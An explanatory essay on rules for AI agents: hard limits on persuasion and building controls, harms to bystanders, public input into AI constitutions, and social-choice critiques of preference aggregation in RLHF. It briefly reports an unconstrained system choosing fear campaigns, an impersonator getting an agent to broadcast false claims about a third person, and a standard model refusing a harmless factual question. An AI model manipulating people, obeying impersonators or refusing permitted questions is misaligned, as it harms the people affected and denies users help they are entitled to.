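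Every ten steps, the system considers six possible campaigns. The filter first rejects any that use fear, contain exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceed an intensity of 0.8. It then scores the rest, weighing their expected effect on cooperation against risks such as manipulation. Because rejection comes before scoring, no expected gain in cooperation can outweigh a violation. If using fear only lowered a campaign's score, one that used fear and scored 0.9 before a 0.3 penalty would still beat an honest one that scored 0.5.

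De Curtò and de Zarzà compared the full system against a version with only hard limits and a version with no limits. They multiplied four measures to get an overall score, so a low value on any one lowers the whole score.

| Measure | Full system | Hard limits only | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
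| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| Overall score | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |

Without limits, the system chose a fear campaign every time. It scored about ten points higher than the full system on cooperation, but about twelve points lower on autonomy and nine lower on fairness.

These drawbacks depend partly on how the terms are defined. Autonomy here is one minus 0.18 times the agents' average exposure, weighted by susceptibility. Nobody observed whether an agent could refuse, and anything that reduces exposure automatically raises the autonomy score. The fairness result also depends on how fairness is measured. The gap in exposure between well-connected and poorly connected agents was 83 per cent smaller under the full system than with no limits. But relative inequality in exposure was higher (a Gini coefficient of 0.254 compared with 0.198), because average exposure had fallen so much.

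Hard limits alone brought most of the benefit. Over five repetitions, the full system's overall score was only 0.011 higher than with hard limits alone, a difference that could be chance. The full system also weakened each campaign's effect by 30 per cent and made it fade faster, so the scoring step may not have caused even that small difference. All 23 campaigns that the filter rejected broke the intensity limit, so a single numerical cap would have caught them. De Curtò and de Zarzà had planted the fear campaigns to test the filter. The language model's own proposals instead made factual claims and appealed to morality.

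### Which rules belong at which level

Ghoroghi's research agenda is the clearest example of rules at two levels, though it is a proposal with illustrative numbers and no experiment. In an office building, separate agents represent the grid, the building's operator, the tenants and a carbon budget. A *verifier*, here a program with a simplified physical model of the building, checks every command before it reaches the equipment.

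| Rule | Who can change it | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Summer temperature between 21 and 26 °C | The parties it binds; the tenants' agent alone can add one degree for compensated events | Verifier blocks the command |
| Never above 28 °C in occupied rooms | Every class of party, with notice and human approval | Verifier blocks the command |
| Safe range for the cooling plant | Same | Verifier blocks the command |
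| Maximum power from the grid | Same | Verifier blocks the command |
| Carbon budget | Same | Audit against meter readings |

The 26-degree limit mostly affects people whose agent can bargain over it, so the parties can easily change it. The 28-degree ceiling protects occupants who have no say in the bargain, including those more vulnerable to heat. Ghoroghi would block an action when the harm is immediate, falls on people who can't renegotiate and is quick to check. One afternoon's carbon emissions are small and hard to forecast, so checking them later does little harm.

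On a summer afternoon, the grid's agent offers to pay for a 120-kilowatt cut in power use. The operator's agent proposes to cut 150 kilowatts by cooling the building less, and the tenants' agent accepts temperatures up to 27 degrees. The verifier predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, give or take one degree, so it could reach 28.5. The verifier refuses within four seconds and gives its reasons. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kilowatts. The verifier now predicts 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 at most, and accepts.

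This outcome depends on the margin of error. With a margin of 1.5 degrees, the second plan could reach 28.4 degrees, and the verifier would refuse it too. Ghoroghi notes that real margins are often larger than one degree, so a verifier may block many harmless plans. The proposal therefore includes a record of the verifier's errors, an appeal to human adjudicators and compensation for wrongful refusals.

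When an ordinary rule conflicts with an entrenched one, the entrenched rule wins. Ghoroghi leaves open what should happen when two entrenched limits conflict, and asks only that their order be explicit and open to challenge. In a heatwave, for example, keeping every room below 28 degrees might take more power than the building is allowed to draw. One way to rank the two limits is to apply the criteria for blocking. If drawing too much power only leads to a fee, the temperature limit should come first, because the owner can pay the fee but the occupants can't undo the harm from the heat. If it could cut off power to a hospital on the same line, the power limit should come first. Whatever order the parties choose, the verifier would satisfy the higher-ranked limit and then come as close as it could to the other.

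A single owner can put hard limits like these into its software without entrenching them, since it has no partners who could change them against its will. Each of the five travel firms does have such partners, so the group could let a simple majority choose which routes to check but require all five votes to change the charge formula, the rules on expulsion, each firm's equal vote, or the accountant's appointment and pay. Changing the ban on selling passengers' records would also require the consent of someone who represents the passengers. Because the accountant already holds the deposits, no firm could escape the charge by deleting a line from its agent's prompt.

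## People affected by agents they do not control: public participation in the rules

The five travel firms can find someone to speak for their passengers, because passengers are customers. But an agent's work also affects people who buy nothing from the firm. Suppose one firm's hotel agent finds a block in Lisbon where flats cost less than hotel rooms, and starts booking them every week. The firm saves money, but the residents now hear suitcases on the stairs at four in the morning. They object that the firm had no right to decide this for them. A better model or a vote among the firm's agents would not help them, because the agent has already done what its owner wanted.

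### How outsiders become involved

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed around one user. They found 118 cases in which an assistant involved someone else and created a risk. The table below has 123 entries because some cases involved more than one kind of person.

| How the other person was involved | Entries |
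|---|---|
| Used the same assistant | 56 |
| Dealt with the user through the assistant | 41 |
| Belonged to a group sharing the assistant or its infrastructure | 3 |
| Was near its sensors, or exposed to what it said or did | 15 |
| Appeared in the user's messages, files or other information | 8 |

The people in the last two rows never operated the assistant. Many of the 41 in the second row had little more control, because the assistant worked for someone else. An agent that can read its owner's email and calendar may infer something private about a friend by combining scattered details. A wearable assistant may record people at the next table in a restaurant. In one study, an impersonator got an agent to broadcast false claims about a third person.

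Researchers had built or tested a response in only 32 of the 118 cases. In another 70, they had only proposed one. Some of the working protections leave the decision to the user. For example, one system for shared virtual reality crops camera images before sending them to a remote model, but only the user, not the people in the picture, confirms the upload. A way for bystanders to opt out is still a proposal. The case counts reflect what researchers have studied, so they don't measure how often such cases occur in daily life.

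Many of these harms don't call for public participation. For example, a filter that discards every voice except the owner's protects diners at the next table, and nobody needs to survey them first. Participation becomes useful when the people affected disagree about the standard. In the Lisbon block, for example, some residents want silence after ten, while others let out their own flats and want more guests.

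### How a thousand Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, ran the best-documented attempt to let the public write an AI system's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. In a March 2023 survey that Huang and colleagues cite, only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screen may have excluded many people whom chatbots would later affect.

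Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that this kind of training could not carry out, such as a duty to report illegal activity.

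To choose among these, the researchers used a score called *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted the participants into groups with similar voting records, and found two. A statement's score is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723. The table applies this threshold to three invented statements, assuming that group A contains 65 per cent of the participants.

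| Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Accepted |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | Rejected |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Accepted |

The first two statements are equally popular overall, but the second fails because too many people in group B doubt it. Even if everyone in one group agrees with a statement, it fails when more than 27.7 per cent of the other group votes against it or chooses to pass, so each group has something close to a veto.

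*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule, and the third row shows why that is partly right. Suppose the 5 per cent who don't agree are people with a disability whom the statement would harm. If they are spread evenly across both groups, the score is still 0.90. The method protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group.

The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the threshold at 0.723. They matched the number because a constitution of similar length was less likely to disrupt training.

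### From votes to a trained model

The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." In this stage of Constitutional AI, a model uses such instructions to pick the better of two answers, and its choices become training data. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

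The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it banned bad behaviour. The public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The two models scored almost the same in general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

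Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the models. Their ratings on a second scale differed by 22 points, so the higher-scoring model would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this scale "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is not entirely clear which model did better.

The lower bias doesn't show that public participation makes better rules. The experiment compared two documents, and an Anthropic employee could have written the principle about disabilities. The experiment also didn't measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow a particular principle.

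The researchers also did not settle what the model should do when principles conflict. Their starting statements included one about prioritising marginalised communities and another about protecting free speech even when the content may be harmful, and a participant could agree with both. The training then left the trade-off to the model, although public guidance might have mattered most there.

### What developers did afterwards

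*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams across 12 countries to explore ways of involving the public at scale. Such grants can produce better procedures, but they don't commit the developer to following the results.

Anthropic's later constitution is an essay of nearly 30,000 words, according to Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance*, while the public's was a list of short principles. Schneider, who studies how online communities govern themselves, was struck that Anthropic chose readable prose over a long list of commands. An essay can explain how to weigh one principle against another, which the public's list could not. But strangers could hardly write such an essay by voting on single sentences, so a public that wanted a say in it would need another way to take part, such as an assembly that discusses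 drafts.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* also cites the 2023 experiment as evidence that public constitutions can be at least as legitimate as developers' own. But Huang and colleagues measured bias, ability and raters' preferences, none of which tests legitimacy.

### Choices that can decide the result

Suppose Lisbon wants a public procedure to set limits on what booking agents may do in residential blocks. The organisers have to decide who counts as affected. If only the 100 residents of a block count, they may ban short lets there. If everyone in the city counts equally, those 100 people have little influence on the result, even if they suffer most of the noise. The owners, the travellers and the hotel cleaners who lose work could also claim a right to take part.

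A random sample of the city can easily miss the people most affected. If the organisers draw 1,000 of the city's 500,000 inhabitants, about four samples in five will include none of the 100 affected residents. An open call would reach those residents, but it would also attract letting companies, and anyone could register several times if nobody checked identities. The organisers could reserve some places for residents and draw the rest at random, though the number of reserved places may decide the outcome.

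Moderators also have power over what residents can vote on. If they reject "no short lets at all" because a booking agent has to book something, residents can't vote for an option that many of them want. Publishing the rejected statements with reasons would at least let residents object.

Finally, someone may be able to overrule the result. Participants in the Anthropic experiment could not require the company to use their constitution in a product, and the company could change the document on its own.

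### The case for social choice

Developers collect human judgments even when they hold no public vote. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices by scoring each answer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. If raters disagree because their values differ, this process combines their preferences by a rule that nobody has openly chosen.

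Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining people's feedback. They expect fairer and more widely accepted systems, with fewer factual mistakes because more people can spot what others miss. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model then learns from the result. They would draw the jurors from everyone the system affects, or let those people elect representatives. Young children and animals would need others to speak for them.

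The hidden rule is often a familiar one. As Conitzer and colleagues note, some standard versions of the method implicitly use the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. The usual reward model gives each answer *y* a score r(y) and assumes that a random person prefers *y* to *z* with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

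With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the best fit satisfies, for every answer *y*,

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of *y*, which is how often people prefer *y* to a randomly chosen alternative. The right side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

Near-copies can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a cheap room. Answer A mentions the residents' complaints about short lets, answer B only recommends a flat, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. With just these two answers, A scores 0.6 and B 0.4. The model then generates B′, a clumsier wording of B. Everyone prefers B to B′, and 60 per cent still prefer A to either. A's average stays at 0.6, but B's rises to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. B now earns the highest reward,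 although most people prefer A and nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce near-copies all the time, so the problem is more serious here than in an election with a fixed list of candidates.

Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative called Nash learning, which trains the model towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority comparison. If one answer beats every other, the model always gives it. If preferences form a cycle, as in the three colleagues' plans for their free evening, the model gives each answer some of the time. Adding exact copies of an answer no longer affects the result, but adding near-copies still can.

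Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. That could satisfy users with different tastes, but it would not help the residents of the block, who have to live with what other people's assistants do.

### Why some researchers reject aggregation

A technical argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If the AI system and each person choose consistently under uncertainty, and the system must follow any preference that everyone shares, then it has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so Lisbon would still have to decide how much a resident's sleep should count against a traveller's savings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that bargaining and social contracts are more workable when people's values conflict. Under that approach, the residents and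 the letting companies would negotiate terms that both could accept.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to the preferences themselves. Raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, and people without expert knowledge mistake fluency for quality. In places where bribery is normal, a model fitted to local preferences might help users pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let public preferences decide only among options within those limits.

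This is a strong objection to treating every click as a vote, but a weaker one to asking people for rules. The Americans who wrote principles in 2023 asked for objectivity and honesty, and the model trained on those principles more readily contradicted a false belief about the moon landing. People may choose better standards when they think about an AI system in general than when they rate an answer that flatters them.

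The fixed limits also leave much undecided. A hotel agent can be competent, accurate, honest and lawful and still fill the block with guests. Kazeev and Phan accept that contested goals within the limits are a matter of legitimate choice, so someone still has to choose among those goals.

### Participation as a condition of legitimacy

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) starts from reasonable disagreement about which rules are right. If experts could prove a rule right, the proof would justify imposing it. Since they can't, those who set the rules need a political justification, and giving everyone affected a say is one way to provide it. This argument doesn't depend on the public choosing better rules. Even if a firm's experts chose a sensible quiet time, the residents could object that the experts had no authority over their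 stairwell.

Steingrüber and Baum think the best version of the argument is about coercion, but that it holds only under four conditions. An AI system's rules must be able to coerce people. That coercion must be illegitimate without further justification, a democratic procedure must be able to justify it, and rule by experts must be unable to avoid it. They discuss users, who can often switch to another product. The residents can't switch, because they never chose the agent, so the first condition seems easier to meet for them.

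They are more cautious about the claim that participation improves decisions. Real voters seldom meet the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, and the theorem could apply to a jury of experts too. People may also vote against their own interests. They suggest one possible compromise, in which the public could supply the considerations that matter, while experts add any that are missing or veto some of them.

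Experts' knowledge is a good reason to give them part of the work. Residents know how much noise they can bear, but an acoustic engineer is more likely to know whether new doors would solve the problem. Participants in the Anthropic experiment never saw how a principle would change a model's answers, so they had to guess the effects of the rules they voted on.

If each of the 38,252 votes in the consultation took 15 seconds, the voting took about 160 hours in total, which is little for a company that trains language models. But rules change and agents work in thousands of communities, so a firm can't hold a consultation for every local rule. It makes sense to reserve public participation for rules that affect many people for a long time.

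The hardest objection to answer is that consultation changes nothing if the participants have no power. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover how a company is run, and that it could draw attention away from that problem. A consultation can still inform a willing developer, as the principle about disabilities shows. But if the developer alone picks the question, moderates the answers and decides whether to use them, the participants are advisers, and calling them legislators would falsely imply that the public had approved the company's decisions. To share power, the developer would have to bind itself in advance, for instance by agreeing that it can't drop a public rule without a second vote.

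### Agents that vote for people

Software might take part on behalf of people who lack the time. Grandi proposes voting avatars that would learn a citizen's views from her past votes, conversations and emails, follow the day's debates and vote for her. She could read the avatar's reasons, correct it or cast the vote herself. Grandi presents this as a short story and a research agenda, without an experiment. He lists open problems such as explaining votes clearly, keeping views private and preventing vote buying.

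Small errors could change the result of a vote if many avatars run on the same model. Suppose 52 per cent of residents oppose short lets and 48 per cent support them. If avatars misread one person in ten on each side, recorded opposition falls only to 51.6 per cent, and the opponents still win. If they misread one opponent in ten as a supporter and make no mistakes about supporters, it falls to 46.8 per cent and the supporters win. A larger turnout wouldn't correct this bias. The organisers could ask a random sample of residents to check their avatars' votes before the result becomes final.

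Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer. A developer could then simulate a vote among thousands of people. The simulation might show that a proposed rule would anger residents, but it can't establish that they consent to it. Unlike a citizen who authorises her avatar and can overrule it, these residents may not know that the simulation exists.

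Schneider has changed his mind about using agents to run a community's government, rather than to vote in it. He used to favour conventional software, which applies a rule the same way every time. He doubted that agents would save work, since people would have to manage them, and thought the models too biased to be trusted as neutral officials. But communities seldom adopted the conventional systems, which were hard to build and easy to game. After reading Anthropic's constitution and watching agents operate computers from plain instructions, he reluctantly came to think that a community could write its own constitution in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. A fixed rule, such as a large majority vote, could override the agent.

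His proposal would let people without technical skills design their own institutions. But it is untested, and the same instructions can lead an agent to act differently on different days. The override therefore needs to run outside the agent, and someone other than the agent's operator should control it. The proposal also gives power to a community's members, and the residents of the Lisbon block are not members of the travel firm.

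The residents' elected city council may already have the authority they need. If the council limits short lets, the limit binds every firm's agents, and each firm can program its software to refuse bookings above it. A promise by one firm to limit its own bookings would help less, because its rivals could book the flats it left empty. If the council has set no limit, the firms could agree on one with the residents' association and give the association a veto over any increase.
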